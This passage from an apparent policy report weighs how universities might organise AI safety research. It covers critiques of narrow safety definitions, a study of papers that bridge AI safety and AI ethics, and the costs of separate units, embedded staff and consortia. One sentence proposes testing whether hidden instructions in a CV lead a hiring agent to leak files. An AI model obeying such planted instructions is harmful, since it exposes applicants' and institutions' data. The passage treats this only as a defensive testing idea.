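Non-profits have weaknesses too. Resolution began with a single funder, although it hopes to find others. It has no authority over AI on any campus, and the next generation of researchers will still need doctoral training. It need not compete with universities, because its budget includes a small amount for other people's research. A university can rarely give its teaching money to a non-profit, so Resolution's success matters more to a donor choosing where to give than to a provost deciding how to spend an existing budget.

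### Which harms count as safety

Some academics fear that a unit with "safety" in its name will neglect people whom AI already harms. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, criticises how governments and companies used the word in late 2023. He thinks they mostly meant that software should work as expected and resist hackers. In his main example, a system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to race or gender. The system has not malfunctioned and nobody has attacked it. If it gives no reasons, the applicant cannot prove discrimination, and the company may still call the system safe.

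Deepak P. is mainly concerned that visible failures get more attention than hidden injustice. He therefore wants developers to disclose their code and training data, the goals they give a system, and the reasons for each decision. His complaint differs from the common one that safety research favours speculative harms, because it would apply even if no one worried about human extinction.

The article is an essay based on a handful of policy documents. Deepak P. compares a 2021 draft with a 2023 press release to show that safety talk had influenced European law, but the two could differ because a press release has to be short. He also treats misalignment as something safety may leave out, although Delaney and colleagues found that companies' safety papers were most often about training models on human preferences, a standard alignment method. His hiring example is still a good warning to a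 unit that tests only for malfunctions and attacks.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They left 19 papers out of the scoring because they could not get the full text.

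| Relationship to the other field | Engages with it? | Combines their concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little | 32 |

Most safety and ethics papers never referred to the other field, and 95.4 per cent of the total were disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only 1.48 per cent of them did.

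Much as critics would expect, only ethics papers covered racial disparity or people's inability to challenge a decision, and only safety papers covered catastrophic risk. Papers in both fields covered misuse, unreliable benchmarks and how to explain a model's decisions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also gives that label to a technical paper whose author had no reason to mention them. The 95.4 per cent figure therefore does not show that most of these researchers are hostile to the other field. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not fully independent.

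The study did not examine funding either, so it cannot show that funding safety takes money from ethics. It does suggest that a unit staffed entirely from one field will probably miss much of the other. This could cause practical mistakes, because a safeguard can create a new harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods to reduce toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups.

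A unit could test for both kinds of harm at once. If a university wants to use an AI agent to sort job applications, testers could check whether hidden instructions in a CV make the agent leak files, and whether the agent ranks similar applicants differently by race. The two tests could share software and records, but they need different expertise. A small unit would have to state in its remit which harms it covers, so that nobody assumes it has checked the rest.

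### Three designs compared

A university can open a separate unit, put safety staff inside its AI institute, or join a consortium. The annual costs below use the pay, benefits and indirect-cost rate from the ten-person budget:

| Design | Arguments it answers best | Main weakness | Example annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | Promoters should not check themselves; specialists need training | Other researchers may leave safety to the unit | $2.75 million for ten people |
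| Safety staff inside an AI institute | Safety belongs in every project; money is short | The staff answer to someone who promotes AI | About $675,000 for three people |
| Consortium | Money is short; safety needs many disciplines | Slow decisions and no automatic authority on any campus | About $577,000 for each of five universities |

A separate unit makes the most sense for a university that will test AI repeatedly or train many researchers. It can also take on work that companies neglect, if its funding lasts long enough. Its head should report to someone other than the chief AI officer, because otherwise the unit would not have much independence. The unit's cost does not include the time its host department must spend processing grants and appointments.

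The second design's cost covers a researcher, a research engineer, a social scientist and $100,000 for computing and other expenses. These people can advise projects from the start, as specialists may do at University College Dublin. But three people cannot run a large testing programme, and the institute's director could assign them to more popular work. A separate budget line, a right to publish and a direct route to the provost would give them some protection.

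Five universities could form a consortium and share one ten-person team. Adding a coordinator at $90,000 plus benefits would bring the total cost to about $2.88 million, or $577,000 per university. If one university left, the other four would have to pay about $721,000 each or dismiss staff. The universities would also have to agree on who employs the team, who owns the results and which models to test first.

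Universities that work together could do research that none of them could afford alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that consortia could pool computing, data and expertise for questions that industry is unlikely to study. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* also calls for collaboration between universities, and for larger teams of academics and software engineers.

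American consortia may get more help with computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre that will work out how to run a permanent national AI resource. The paper questions whether the resource will reach researchers at poorer institutions and whether they will know how to use it. A consortium's engineers could help these researchers, but would still have to be paid.

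Shared staff would not automatically have authority over a member university's tools. *The Buffalo Statement for Public AI*, from the University at Buffalo, describes one possible arrangement, in which institutions agree on common principles and apply them locally. For example, the consortium could set a standard test for agents that handle student records, and each university could decide who must stop an agent that fails it.

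A university could combine the last two designs by placing three safety staff in its AI institute and sharing a consortium's testing team. This would cost about $1.25 million a year, less than half the cost of its own ten-person unit. The provost would still have to give someone outside the institute the power to stop a tool, which would add little to the budget but might be unpopular with the institute's director.
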